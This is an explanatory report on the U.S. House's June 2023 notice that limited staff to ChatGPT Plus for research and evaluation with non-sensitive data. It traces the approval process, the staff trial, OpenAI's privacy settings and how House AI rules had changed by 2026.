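# The U.S. House's June 2023 Notice on Staff Use of ChatGPT

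## Who approves software for House offices, and how ChatGPT reached them

In June 2023 Catherine L. Szpindor, the Chief Administrative Officer (CAO) of the U.S. House of Representatives, sent all House staff a short notice about ChatGPT, OpenAI's AI chatbot. *Only ChatGPT Plus Chat Bot Authorized for Use with Non-Sensitive Data* (Szpindor, 2023) allowed House offices to use ChatGPT Plus, the paid subscription version, and no other product of its kind. They could use it only for research and evaluation, only with non-sensitive data and only with its privacy settings turned on.

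Because the House divides control over its offices and its technology, Szpindor did not employ most of the people she was writing to, and the decision she announced formally belonged to a committee.

### Separate offices, shared technology

The House has 435 voting members and six non-voting members, and each runs a separate office with its own staff and way of working. According to the House's *Technology Services Statement of Work* (2026), a contract document, there are 441 member offices and more than 50 committee, leadership and support offices. These offices together have about 12,000 staff, and members keep about 950 district offices.

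Each member decides how their office answers its mail or drafts a press release. John Clocker (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, his written testimony as Deputy CAO, applied that principle to chatbots, saying that each member would have to decide how much the office used them, whatever House policies and guidance might say. *Can Congress Use AI*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, reports that the technology departments of both chambers similarly approve tools but avoid telling offices exactly how to use them, because they want members to set the comfort level for their own staff.

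House offices share a network and the systems that run on it, and the Chief Administrative Officer (CAO) is responsible for these. The House created the post in 1995 and elects the officer at the start of each Congress. The House's institutional history page *Chief Administrative Officers of the House* lists the officer's responsibilities as computer systems, finances, human resources, media and procurement.

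The formal definition of the job, in clause 4(a) of Rule II of the *Rules of the House of Representatives*, is much less detailed. It gives the CAO "operational and financial responsibility for functions as assigned by the Committee on House Administration" and makes the CAO subject to the committee's "policy direction and oversight". The clause lists no functions and does not mention computers. The CAO runs House technology because the committee, a panel of members from both parties, assigned the CAO that task. The House removed the phrase about policy direction in 2001 and restored it in 2015, so it was in force when Szpindor wrote. She also had to report to the committee every six months on each function under her, including any new policies. The House or the Speaker could remove her. The rule gives the CAO no independent power to make policy for members' offices.

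### How an outside service gets approved

The House keeps its computer-security rules in a numbered series of House Information Security Policies, or HISPOLs. HISPOL 17, "Protecting House Data in the Cloud", dates from 2016. According to the synopsis in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Cybersecurity Policy Glossary* (2025), it covers information that cloud-based technologies store or process. It sets out how the CAO's staff review a proposed service and names the Committee on House Administration as the authorizing official.

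The U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Services*, a page of instructions for vendors, defines a cloud service as any outside service that will store or process House data off the House network. Staff may use such a service for official business only if the Committee on House Administration has specifically authorized it. ChatGPT fits the definition because whatever a staffer types travels to OpenAI's servers, where the model composes the reply. It therefore needed approval on the same grounds as a videoconferencing tool, under a policy that was already seven years old. In its *Flash Report* (2023), a series of updates on AI in the House, the committee wrote that requests for more tools like ChatGPT Plus would go through a process similar to the one for other cloud services.

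In the ordinary course, approval begins with an office that wants the product. A company cannot apply alone: an interested House office has to sponsor the software and submit it, and the software has to be finished, since the House does not accept products still in beta testing. The CAO's staff then conduct four reviews at the same time:

- The vendor review covers the company's maturity, its finances and its past work for the federal government.
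- The risk review is the core of the cybersecurity check. Staff identify the product's security controls and its weaknesses.
- The technical review deals with the effect on House systems, how the company maintains the data and how it supports customers.
- In the contract and legal review, staff read the terms of service and license agreements and make sure that they contain language to protect the House.

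The CAO then recommends whether to approve the service, and the committee decides. The office that requested the service receives the decision, which may also be posted on HouseNet, the House's internal website.

Some of the common grounds for refusal are technical, such as weak encryption or a login that relies on a password alone. Others are legal. The House may turn down a foreign-owned company based abroad, because House offices might then become subject to another country's laws. It may also refuse a company that will not change its terms for House users on indemnification (who bears the cost if use of the product leads to a legal claim), data ownership, and the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, which protects members from having to answer in court for their legislative acts. The page is undated, and a few of its grounds, such as unvetted AI models, may date from after 2023.

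The Committee on House Administration tells staff in its *User's Guide for Member & Committee Offices* (2024, last updated June 2026) that the House has negotiated changes to most cloud providers' terms. It tells them to register their accounts with a House email address, or by another listed procedure, so that the changes apply. A staffer who signs up with a private address may get the same contract as any other customer.

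Authorization only puts a product on the permitted list. Vendors still have to sell it office by office, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Technology Services* page. The list has grown quickly. The U.S. House of Representatives' *IT Modernization Response* (2020) reported over 70 services in October of that year, and Clocker reported about 160 in January 2024.

### ChatGPT and the April 2023 trial

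OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. A user types a question or an instruction, and the program replies in ordinary prose. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on enormous amounts of text. Harris and Wilson (2024), in *Representative Bodies in the AI Era*, a study for the nonprofit POPVOX Foundation, explain that such a model learns the structure of language from that text and so predicts the next word with increasing accuracy. ChatGPT's answers can be fluent but false. In spring 2023 anyone could use the basic version for free. The main attraction of ChatGPT Plus, a $20-a-month subscription for individuals, was GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful model.

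Members of Congress used ChatGPT in public well before the House had a position on it. On January 26, 2023, Rep. Jake Auchincloss of Massachusetts delivered a floor speech written by AI. Harris and Wilson report that he was the first member to do so. In March, Rep. Nancy Mace of South Carolina opened a hearing on AI with remarks from ChatGPT.

The House's own trial began in April, when the House Digital Service, a small team in the CAO's technology division, obtained 40 ChatGPT Plus licenses and offered them to congressional offices. The trade publication FedScoop broke the news. Two months later, its article *Congressional AI proponent Ted Lieu pushes back on ChatGPT restrictions* called the licenses the first publicized congressional use of the tool, though that overlooks earlier use by Auchincloss and Mace. The licenses were the first known case of the House supplying ChatGPT to its own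 staff. Offices told FedScoop they were using the chatbot to draft replies to constituents and press documents, summarize long texts, write policy papers and, in some cases, produce bill language. Most of this is routine writing that junior staff do a lot of, so the chatbot's appeal to a small office is easy to see.

Offices in the AI Advisory Group got ChatGPT Plus free and in return sent the House Digital Service regular, detailed reports on what had worked and what had failed. The Digital Service removed the names, summarized the reports and shared them, first with the other participants and then with the rest of the House. Harris and Wilson, who call the advisory group a working group, say it was announced on April 24 and that the CAO set it up at the direction of the Committee on House Administration.

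Participation soon outgrew the first 40 licenses. Clocker told the committee that the first phase included over 200 staffers from approximately 150 offices. The committee's December 2023 update reported the same number of staffers, but from over 120 offices. Neither source gave a final number of licenses. Clocker described the early feedback as very positive, particularly about time saved.

Harris and Wilson report that the CAO also published advice on safeguarding sensitive congressional data to accompany the new group. *Unleashing Efficiency*, a guide for congressional offices from the Foundation for American Innovation and POPVOX Foundation, contains the fullest public version of the House Digital Service's guidance and reproduces the team's list of risks word for word. The guide is undated, so the wording may be somewhat later than April.

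The team wrote that these tools had broad and permissive privacy policies, so sharing a text with one "should be considered as a public release". For example, it said, if a staffer pasted in part of a draft bill, the chatbot might later include pieces of it in answers to members of the public. The team therefore told offices not to share internal or sensitive documents, including drafts of legislation, speeches and press releases. This partly conflicted with what offices had told FedScoop they wanted. A staffer could ask the chatbot for a first draft of a press release, but could not paste in the office's own draft for polishing.

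### The reviews, the changed terms and the notice

While staff were trying out ChatGPT Plus, the CAO's lawyers and security specialists were examining it. The best account is Clocker's testimony of January 30, 2024, to the committee that oversees his office. He said the CAO began work when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, with the committee's support and without waiting for an office to sponsor a chatbot. Its Office of Administrative Counsel and Office of Cybersecurity carried out legal and security reviews of three commercial products: ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat, later renamed Copilot.

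Of these off-the-shelf products, the committee approved only ChatGPT Plus, for limited use, in June 2023. Clocker said it could do so "as a result of securing changes to ChatGPT's legal Terms and Conditions". He said the other products still did not meet House requirements in January 2024, but did not say which requirements they failed.

He also did not say what OpenAI had agreed to change, and no known public document lists the changes. They may have concerned the House's usual demands (indemnification, data ownership, Speech or Debate), but the House makes those demands of all vendors, so they don't establish what changed in this contract. The changed terms may have helped protect House data, but Szpindor did not mention them to staff and justified the choice of the Plus version only by its privacy features.

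HISPOL 17 requires the committee's authorization before staff use a cloud service for official business, yet offices in the Advisory Group had ChatGPT Plus from April and the committee approved it only in June. If the committee directed the group's creation, as Harris and Wilson write, it presumably accepted the trial. Clocker did not explain what permission covered the use before June.

Szpindor dated the notice Friday, June 23, 2023, but the news site Axios, which published the first report, wrote in *Scoop* that it went to House staff on Monday morning, June 26. Harris and Wilson also use the Monday date in their timeline. The most likely explanation is that Szpindor's office prepared the text on Friday and sent it after the weekend.

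Accounts also differ on who issued the notice. *Unleashing Efficiency* refers readers to a House policy "issued by the House Digital Service". The notice carries Szpindor's signature and lists the Office of the Chief Administrative Officer (CAO) as the sender. In it, she attributes the authorization, which she calls provisional, to the Committee on House Administration. The confusion is understandable because the House Digital Service is part of the CAO's organization and had represented the trial publicly. Its contribution to the notice was a link to a page with the AI Advisory Group's guidance on accuracy, bias, cybersecurity and copyright, which Szpindor encouraged interested offices to read. Staffers could also sign up there to join the group.

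## Which chatbot staff could use, and for what

Szpindor authorized only ChatGPT Plus, so staff could not use the free version of ChatGPT, Google's Bard, Microsoft's Bing Chat or Anthropic's Claude.

The notice excluded all other large language model software, not only chatbots. If a vendor had added a large language model to the software offices use for constituent mail, the feature would have needed its own approval. In January 2024, Clocker likewise said that cloud services already on the House's approved list would need a new security review if they added AI features. Everyday House software already included simpler AI, such as Word's writing suggestions and Teams' meeting transcripts.

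Szpindor presented the limit as temporary. She said the House had authorized no other product "currently" and directed staff to a HouseNet page that listed which services were authorized, in review, or not authorized.

### Where an experiment becomes workflow

The limit on use was harder to apply. Szpindor allowed ChatGPT Plus for "research and evaluation only". Her one-sentence explanation was that offices could experiment with how the tool might help congressional operations but could not "incorporate it into regular workflow".

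The notice plainly allows a legislative assistant to paste a published bill into ChatGPT Plus and ask for a one-page summary to see whether the result is any good. Suppose the assistant then does this every morning with the bills introduced the day before and forwards the summaries to the member. On any normal reading that is regular workflow, even if the assistant still calls it a trial. The summaries are made the same way, but the office now counts on them and the member reads them as an ordinary briefing.

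It is less clear whether staff could use ChatGPT to reply to a constituent. Suppose a staffer asks for a first draft of a letter about farm subsidies, without pasting in anything the constituent wrote, then edits the draft and mails it. The letter is official business and a real person receives it, but Szpindor did not forbid offices to use what the chatbot produced. One letter sent to find out whether a ChatGPT draft saves time still counts as an "experiment", and offices would learn little about the tool's value for mail if their tests never produced a usable letter. If the staffer then starts every reply this way, the office has gone beyond the experimenting that the notice allowed.

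The notice doesn't specify when experimenting with the chatbot becomes regular use. It sets no limit on the number of uses, no date by which an experiment has to end, and no test, such as whether staff still do the same task the old way for comparison. Szpindor did not require offices outside the AI Advisory Group to keep any written record, so such an office could go on evaluating ChatGPT Plus indefinitely. The most workable dividing line is probably whether the office relies on the chatbot enough that its work would slow down without it, though the notice doesn't mention this.

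### What the trial offices did with ChatGPT Plus

Offices in the AI Advisory Group could more plausibly call their use research, because they had to report on it to the House Digital Service in return for free licenses. Clocker reported that the 200-odd staffers in the first phase used ChatGPT Plus to proofread, to draft memos, press releases and letters, to summarize reports and articles, and to format data.

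They also reported that ChatGPT Plus gave unreliable answers to questions about legislative text, made mistakes when compiling information about court cases, misread the context of social media posts, and had trouble writing in a member's own voice. For a congressional office, an error about what a statute provides is more serious than a press release that sounds wrong, because an editor can fix the press release but a junior staffer may not notice the legal error.

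Clocker quoted three anonymous comments from users, all favorable. One said the chatbot kept "trivial work" away from interns and staff assistants. Another wrote that it had helped the office "decrease the response time on all of our correspondence with constituents". If ChatGPT sped up replies to all its mail, that office had very likely made it part of its regular workflow.

The comment is weak evidence that offices ignored the notice, though. It is undated and may predate the notice, since the trial began two months before Szpindor wrote. The users had volunteered for the trial, so they were probably keener on the tool than most staff, and the testimony includes only a few of their remarks. Clocker described the time savings as "perceived" and gave no measurements.

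A December 2023 table in the Committee on House Administration's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy & Implementation* (2023) is stronger evidence. It lists ways in which the House was "currently using AI", including "AI-generated constituent correspondence", first drafts of talking points, internal memos and help with bill drafting. The table does not include the names of the tools or how often staff used them. But ChatGPT Plus was then the only large language model that the House had authorized, and staff were still restricted to using it for research and evaluation. The committee had imposed that restriction itself, yet it listed AI-generated constituent mail without any sign of disapproval.

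### How the use limit gave way

The Committee on House Administration wrote in the same report that the CAO was "actively discussing" the restriction, and that staff might be able to use ChatGPT Plus or similar tools in normal work "as soon as 2024", with what it called critical caveats.

The CAO stopped paying for ChatGPT Plus in February 2024. According to the Committee on House Administration (2024), offices that still wanted it had to pay for it themselves but no longer had to report to the CAO, which hoped the change would increase use. Dropping the reports seemed inconsistent with the notice, because they had made the trial an evaluation. In March 2024, the CAO gave the committee a first draft of the House-wide AI policy that the committee had requested in August 2023.

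The trial's second phase began in January 2024 and moved from members' offices to the House's own administration. Clocker planned tests in finance, procurement and human resources, including spotting anomalies in financial data and writing job descriptions. Later that year the Committee on House Administration (2024) published a short concluding report on the group. The committee judged that the group had shown a large language model to be useful in House offices, and recommended the trial as a template for testing other new technologies. The report included no figures on accuracy or time saved.

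The House AI policy took effect at the end of August 2024. Nextgov's *House of Representatives adopts baseline policy for AI use* (2024) reported its announcement that September. According to the committee, the policy defines permissible and prohibited uses, so staff could check whether a task was listed rather than decide whether their use still counted as experimenting. The House has not published the full policy.

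The best public account of the current rules is a Washington Post investigation of August 2026, which also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*. Staff may not put sensitive material such as constituent information into a chatbot, generate deepfakes, use AI to make personnel decisions or let it finalize legislation. They may use a chatbot to help write a bill, as long as a person finishes it, and to draft a reply to a constituent, as long as they don't enter anything that identifies the constituent.

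Under these rules, staff may use a chatbot for the daily bill summary and for letters that the office actually sends. The *Inquirer* article reports that in summer 2026 a staffer for Rep. Anna Paulina Luna of Florida pasted an answer from Claude, including its time stamp, into the public summary of an amendment to the annual defense bill. This was embarrassing but broke no House rule. In June 2023 it would have broken the limit on which chatbot staff could use, and a summary filed with a live amendment would have been hard to pass off as research.

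### From one product to several

The product limit lasted well into 2024. Axios' *Congress bans staff use of Microsoft's AI Copilot* reports that in March, Szpindor told offices that Copilot was "unauthorized for House use" and that the House would remove it from all its Windows devices and block it. The CAO's Office of Cybersecurity had deemed Copilot a risk to users because of "the threat of leaking House data to non-House approved cloud services".

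The notice had already excluded Copilot under its earlier name, Bing Chat. The technical block was the new part of what Axios called a ban, and it applied only to the commercial version. The CAO's office said it would evaluate Microsoft's planned government version separately, and the Committee on House Administration added that offices could still use ChatGPT Plus.

The House AI policy then set up a regular process for considering other tools. In *CHA, CAO Announce House of Representatives AI Policy* (2024), the Committee on House Administration invited all House staff to propose tools or ideas. A staffer fills in an online form, and the CAO's cybersecurity staff investigate the proposal. Senior staff in the AI Center of Excellence, a joint effort of the House Digital Service and the Office of Cybersecurity, then discuss it, and the CAO sends a recommendation to the committee. This resembles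 the older review of cloud services, except that staff can propose a new use as well as a new product. The CAO also began giving staff a list of the uses it had vetted and the status of each.

The process can be very slow. Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, who used to work for the committee, described one case in *The Future of Constituent Engagement* (2025), her testimony to its modernization subcommittee. Her organization built a chatbot for new congressional staff and submitted it through a congressional sponsor in February 2025. By mid-December the House had neither approved nor refused it. Wilson said members had told her of similar delays with other tools.

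Three months later, Wilson (2026) told House appropriators in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology* that reviews of more than a year were not uncommon and that some applicants never received a formal answer. She blamed the use of the same assessment for every submission, however small the risk. Wilson had an interest because her own organization was waiting for a decision, but she was also asking Congress to give the CAO $500,000 to speed up reviews.

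Figures from the Office of the Chief Administrative Officer suggest that it is processing more products, and possibly doing so faster. Its *Semiannual Report* (2026) counts 26 new cloud products that staff processed for final approval between January and June 2026, still under HISPOL 17. The office's AI staff supported recommendations for 15 AI services. The report does not name the services or give the length of the reviews.

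Copilot's return was the largest change. The CAO began testing a version of it in the third quarter of 2024. PYMNTS's *US House to Offer Microsoft Copilot to Members and Staffers* reported in September 2025 that the House would offer up to 6,000 one-year licenses, with a rollout through November. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, offices could sign up from January 2026, so the rollout may have run late. House officials chose Copilot because the House already used Microsoft software and they thought keeping congressional work in one system was safer. By August 2026, about half the licenses were in use, covering roughly a quarter of House staff.

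### What the House allows in 2026

According to Wilson's interview with AEI, by June 2026 the House had approved ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and offered Copilot across the institution. The *Inquirer* article lists the same four products. Staff can therefore use three products that the 2023 notice excluded.

It is less clear which versions of ChatGPT the House now permits. In early 2025 the news site NOTUS reported that officials had cleared "ChatGPT Pro" in September 2024. OpenAI did not launch a plan of that name until December 2024, so the name was probably a mistake for ChatGPT Plus. In September 2025 the House was also evaluating ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that organizations buy and manage centrally. In June 2026 the CAO released a secure chatbot for all staff, which it called the House's "first premium enterprise AI solution", but it did not name the product in its report.

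Later accounts refer only to "ChatGPT", so it is unclear whether approval covers Plus, Pro, Enterprise or some combination, or whether the free version is still off limits. Staff can check internally, but outsiders cannot. Wilson told FedScoop, for its article *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*, that neither chamber has a public list of approved tools.

No known public document withdraws the notice. The committee did not mention it when announcing the House AI policy or in its report for that quarter. The policy's text is unpublished and may contain a repeal clause. In practice the notice no longer applies, because its ban on large language models other than ChatGPT conflicts with the approval of Claude, Gemini and Copilot.

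### What the spending records show

House offices still spend far more on ChatGPT than on Claude. Quartz (2026) reported that the business news channel CNBC had analyzed the House's Statement of Disbursements, a quarterly public record of its offices' spending, for the year to March 31, 2026. CNBC found at least $113,740 in payments to identifiable AI vendors, of which $100,580 went to ChatGPT in 798 transactions and $13,160 to Claude in 37.

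These two amounts add up to the total, so ChatGPT's 88 percent is in effect its share of a two-product market. POPVOX, a civic-technology group, put ChatGPT's share at about 72 percent in a separate count. That count included other kinds of AI software, such as the transcription service Otter.ai, and covered a slightly longer period, from January 2025 to March 2026.

Both counts miss a great deal. CNBC's leaves out free accounts, most Senate spending and AI included in larger software contracts. The Next Web's *Congress hasn't written AI's rules yet* notes that it also omits purchases that staff make themselves and later claim back. The biggest gap is Copilot, which POPVOX did not find named in any payment, although the CAO paid Microsoft about $2.2 million over the period under generic descriptions. At the 2023 price of $20 a month, $100,580 would pay for about 420 ChatGPT Plus subscriptions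 for a year, while staff were using some 3,000 Copilot licenses by August 2026. ChatGPT leads in the purchases that outsiders can see, but this does not show that staff use it most.

Quartz and The Next Web both trace that lead partly to the first 40 licenses in 2023. The Next Web argues that the name had stuck by the time restrictions arrived, which it misdates to 2024 instead of June 2023. The early choice may well have helped OpenAI, since offices used to one product had little reason to switch. ChatGPT Plus was the only authorized chatbot until at least January 2024, and NOTUS still listed Copilot as under consideration in early 2025.

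But ChatGPT might have led in House offices even if the committee had approved three chatbots in 2023, because it had other advantages that did not come from the House. Marci Harris, who heads the POPVOX Foundation, told CNBC that the name was almost synonymous with AI, and compared it to Kleenex. OpenAI also helped run training sessions for senior congressional staff. Interest in rival products grew only after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026.

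The Senate allowed ChatGPT, Bard and Bing Chat in 2023, according to FedScoop, with similar limits to research and evaluation or non-sensitive data. If Senate offices had spread their spending more evenly across AI vendors than House offices did, that would suggest that the House's choice to allow only ChatGPT made a difference. The comparison isn't possible with current records, because POPVOX found no payments in the Senate data to OpenAI, Anthropic or any other AI vendor it searched for.

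## What staff could type in, and what the privacy settings did

Szpindor told staff to use ChatGPT Plus only with "non-sensitive data" but did not define the term. She gave one example, telling them not to paste in "any blocks of text that have not already been made public".

The rule and its example conflate sensitive information, non-public information and pasted blocks of text. Information is sensitive if disclosing it could harm a person, an office or the House, and non-public if nobody has released it. An unpublished list of lunch orders is non-public but hardly sensitive. Pasting is only one way to enter information into the chatbot, and a staffer could also type a damaging secret in a few words.

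### The House's older definition of sensitive

The House already had a definition of sensitive information. Its *Information Security Policy for the Protection of Sensitive Information* (2006) lists procurement, financial, proprietary, privacy-related and some technical information as generally sensitive, and makes "data owners" responsible for judging their own information. It also covers items that are harmless alone but revealing when combined. For example, a roster of security staff and a list of training courses might together show which security technology the House uses. This applies well to chatbots, because a long conversation can collect many small facts in one place.

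A companion questionnaire, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Guidelines for Determining Information Sensitivity* (2006), is more specific. Answering "yes" to any question makes the information sensitive. The questions cover draft bills, preparation for hearings, memos and letters within the House, and constituents' names, addresses and phone numbers. They also cover an office's phone bills and lease. The House publishes its offices' spending every quarter, so information can be public and still count as sensitive.

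The House updated the policy in 2010. A July 2025 House glossary still lists that update, along with a 2006 questionnaire that has a new number and a slightly longer title. So the older definition was probably in force when Szpindor wrote, but she did not refer staff to it.

### Five test cases

The table applies the three ideas to material that a House office might handle in an ordinary week.

| What the staffer enters | Already public? | Sensitive under the 2006 questionnaire? | Pasted as a block? | Result under the notice |
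|---|---|---|---|---|
| A published bill | Yes | No | Yes | Allowed |
| An unreleased draft bill | No | Yes | Yes | Barred |
| A constituent's letter | No | Yes | Yes | Barred |
| A paraphrase of a private meeting | No | Usually | No, typed | Unclear, probably barred |
| A constituent's public post revealing an illness | Yes | Yes, if it identifies the person | Yes | Unclear |

Staff can safely paste a published bill into ChatGPT, but their questions about it may reveal sensitive information. For example, "Find the weak points in this bill, which my boss will vote against" discloses a position that the member may not have announced. The general limit to non-sensitive data covers this sentence, although Szpindor's example, which concerns pasted text, does not.

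Her example rules out the draft bill and the constituent's letter. Removing the constituent's name and address would not make the letter acceptable, because the rest is still a block of unpublished text. A form letter from an advocacy campaign may be acceptable if the group has posted the wording on its website. A staffer could then paste the posted version and leave out everything about the person who sent the letter.

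The notice is less clear about paraphrasing than about pasting. An aide might type three sentences about what another member's office said privately about a pending deal. The better reading is that the notice forbids this, even though the aide pasted nothing. Szpindor introduced the ban on pasting with "for example", so the limit covers more than pasting, and the questionnaire treats both communications within the House and information given in confidence as sensitive. A note that two offices met to choose a date for a joint event may not be barred, and many private meetings fall between these two cases. If the data owner decides, as the 2006 policy provides, two offices could reach different answers about the same meeting.

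The constituent has published the post about an illness, so the example does not forbid pasting it, even though it connects a named person with a medical condition. The questionnaire's note that published statements are not confidential appears under legislative information, not constituent information. Anyone can read the post online, but a staffer who pastes it may also disclose that the person has asked a member of Congress for help, which is not public. The notice does not settle the case, and a careful office would leave the post out.

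*Generative AI Use Policy*, a later template for congressional offices, avoids some of these problems. It bars staff from entering personal information, which includes health information and constituent case details, and sensitive information, which includes unpublished draft legislation and internal strategic discussions. It does not distinguish between typing and pasting, and it advises staff to leave information out when in doubt.

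### Treating a chatbot as a public place

In guidance that the Foundation for American Innovation and POPVOX Foundation reproduced, the House Digital Service had told staff to treat sharing text with such a tool as releasing it publicly. This was a simpler test than the notice's. Under it, a staffer who would not publish a summary of a private meeting should not type it into ChatGPT. The test is less helpful for the post about an illness, which is already public.

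The team feared that parts of a draft bill would turn up in other users' answers, which could happen through training. The June version of OpenAI's *Privacy Policy* (2023) allowed the company to train the models behind ChatGPT on what people typed, unless they opted out. A model trained on a draft bill might reproduce a passage for a stranger who asked about the same subject. The chance was probably small for any one document, since language models mostly reproduce text that appeared many times in their training data. But an office had no practical way to remove a passage from a trained model.

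Treating everything typed into ChatGPT as public was a precaution. OpenAI did not publish users' conversations, and by the time of the notice users could stop it from training on new ones.

### What turning off chat history changed

OpenAI announced the chat-history setting on April 25, 2023, two months before the notice. Unless a user turned chat history off, ChatGPT saved each conversation in a sidebar, where the user could reopen it, and OpenAI could use the conversation for training.

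When a user turned history off, new conversations did not appear in the sidebar, and OpenAI did not use them to train its models. OpenAI still kept them for 30 days. It said it would review them only when needed to monitor for abuse, and would permanently delete them after the 30 days.

The announcement included no similar promise about conversations started with history on. A staffer who joined the House trial in April and changed the setting only after reading the notice would have protected new chats, but not necessarily those from the previous two months.

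Users also could not restore chats they had made with history off, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT adds training data opt-out and becomes more business-friendly*. For up to 30 days, OpenAI therefore held a copy of a conversation that the staffer could no longer open. This was inconvenient for offices that were supposed to be evaluating the tool, because they had to copy out any results they wanted to keep.

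Users could also opt out of training on new conversations by filling in a form, which OpenAI described as less easy than the new setting. Szpindor did not mention the form. She told staff to enable the privacy settings on ChatGPT's settings menu and said they were "disabled by default".

That instruction was easy to misread. Chat history was on by default, and users had to turn it off to get the privacy protection. A staffer looking for a setting to turn on could have left chat history on. Szpindor did give staff a link to OpenAI's announcement, which explained the setting correctly.

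### The notice's two privacy claims

Szpindor wrote that the settings ensured "your history is not preserved" and that OpenAI would not incorporate staff's interactions into the model. OpenAI had made the same promise about the model, but the claim about history was too strong because the company kept the conversations for 30 days and its employees could read them in some circumstances.

In her defense, "chat history" was OpenAI's name for the sidebar feature, and the sidebar did not keep these chats. A technically minded reader might have understood the sentence that way, but most staff would probably have concluded that OpenAI kept nothing. The 30-day retention period appeared only in the linked announcement.

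The chat-history setting that Szpindor told staff to use cannot explain why ChatGPT Plus was safer than the free version, because both had it. She wrote that Plus "incorporates important privacy features that are necessary to protect House data", and Axios reported that the paid version had these features "unlike the free service". But OpenAI had announced that the setting was "rolling out to all users", and The Decoder confirmed that it was available on both free and paid accounts. Neither described any privacy feature reserved for subscribers.

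The best argument for preferring Plus to the free version is that the House had secured changes to OpenAI's terms. If those changes applied only to House staff with Plus accounts, a Plus account could have been safer than a free one with the same settings. An office might also reasonably prefer a product covered by terms its own lawyers had negotiated.

This is plausible, but the evidence is incomplete. Clocker, who disclosed the changes, did not say they were limited to the paid version. It is not known whether they shortened the 30-day storage period, restricted who at OpenAI could read a chat, or dealt with storage at all. A clause confirming that the House owned its data, for instance, would not by itself have made OpenAI delete the data sooner. And if the negotiated terms were the real reason for choosing Plus, the reason Szpindor gave staff was incorrect.

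### Why staff still needed a data limit

The chat-history setting controlled what OpenAI trained on and what the user saw in the sidebar. With history on or off, OpenAI received and stored whatever a staffer typed.

Three months before the notice, a software bug had shown the risk of storing chats. OpenAI explained in *March 20 ChatGPT outage* that the bug let some users see the titles of other people's chats, and possibly the first message of someone else's new conversation. This could happen even if the chats were never used for model training. Having a paid account added a risk for some users, because the same bug may have exposed payment information for 1.2 percent of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period.

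OpenAI fixed the bug, and a month later it introduced the chat-history setting. Turning history off would have kept new chats out of the sidebar, where the titles had leaked. OpenAI still kept those chats for 30 days, during which another security failure could have exposed them or an employee could have reviewed them for abuse. OpenAI's June 2023 privacy policy also allowed it to share personal information with vendors and service providers in certain circumstances without further notice to the user.

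The House's 2006 policy had stricter conditions for sensitive information. Users could not send it over the internet without protection such as encryption, and outside vendors had to sign a non-disclosure agreement before receiving any. Encrypting a message on its way to OpenAI protects it from eavesdroppers, but OpenAI has to decrypt it to answer. Unless the negotiated terms included a promise of confidentiality, staff could meet the policy only by keeping sensitive data out of ChatGPT.

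### How the controls and the 30-day promise changed

In 2023 the chat-history setting also controlled training, so a user who wanted to keep old chats in the sidebar had to let OpenAI train on them or find the separate opt-out form. OpenAI changed this in late April 2024. BGR's *ChatGPT Got A Big Privacy Upgrade* reported that users of both the free version and Plus could now keep their history and still refuse training.

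OpenAI's current help page, *Data controls in ChatGPT*, describes two tools. The "Improve the model for everyone" switch controls whether OpenAI trains on a user's chats. It is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts, and turning it off neither deletes nor hides saved chats. A temporary chat is closer to the 2023 setting because it stays out of the history, OpenAI does not train on it, and the company may keep it for up to 30 days for safety purposes. A staffer following Szpindor's instruction today would need temporary chats, because turning off the training switch alone would leave every conversation saved.

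Even when a user has opted out of training, OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if the user gives an answer in it a thumbs up or thumbs down. A staffer testing the tool could easily trigger this by rating answers to record which ones were good.

In 2025, OpenAI could not fully keep its promise to delete users' chats, because a federal court ordered it to preserve them as possible evidence in The New York Times' copyright infringement suit against the company. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, including deleted chats that OpenAI would normally have removed within 30 days. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise. If a House staffer deleted a chat on a Plus account in the summer of 2025, it would have disappeared from the account, but OpenAI would have kept a copy.

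OpenAI's duty to keep new data under that order ended on September 26, 2025. In October the company said it was still storing some user data from April to September 2025, which only a small legal and security team could access. Its standard policy had always allowed longer storage when the law required it, but the notice's sentence about history did not mention this exception.

The Times also wanted older conversations. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes a demand for 20 million randomly selected consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. That period includes the House trial and the months after the notice. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported that the company would comply with an order to produce the logs while continuing its appeal. OpenAI said it was first removing personal details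 from the chats, and that the Times would have to keep the chats confidential.

No public evidence shows that any House conversation was in the sample. If a staffer turned history off in June 2023, as Szpindor required, and OpenAI deleted the chats after 30 days, as it had promised, those chats were gone long before the Times asked for them. Chats that staff had left in their history could still have been available to sample.

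### Constituent data in 2026

The House still bars staff from putting constituent information into chatbots, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in August 2026. An earlier New York Times story, which ran in The Spokesman-Review as *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*, describes the rule as a ban on using a constituent's personal information in casework, in which offices help people deal with federal agencies. The story relies on the POPVOX Foundation's review of the internal policy. Staff may use AI to write to constituents if a manager approves.

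The current rule is clearer than the notice was about the post revealing an illness. A staffer who enters the post with the person's name to work on a case is using a constituent's personal information, whether or not it is public. The position on draft bills, however, seems to have become more permissive. Staff may now use a chatbot to help write legislation, which would be difficult without entering some unpublished text. The unpublished policy may specify which drafts count as sensitive.

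Offices are also using these tools on a scale that makes the limit harder to apply. Rep. Julie Fedorchak of North Dakota said her office had used ChatGPT to build a searchable database of legislation and constituent materials, Quartz reported. Quartz did not report whether the materials identified anyone. If the office removed names and other personal details, the database may have complied with the rule.

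In the Washington Post investigation that the *Inquirer* republished, a Republican aide said he had loaded years of text messages and all his phone contacts into a personal Claude account to keep track of reporters. In June 2023, this would have clearly broken the ban on pasting in unpublished text. He knew that constituent data was still forbidden, but said of the other rules, "I don't know all of them."

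## Whether the notice was binding, and whether it was Congress's first AI rule

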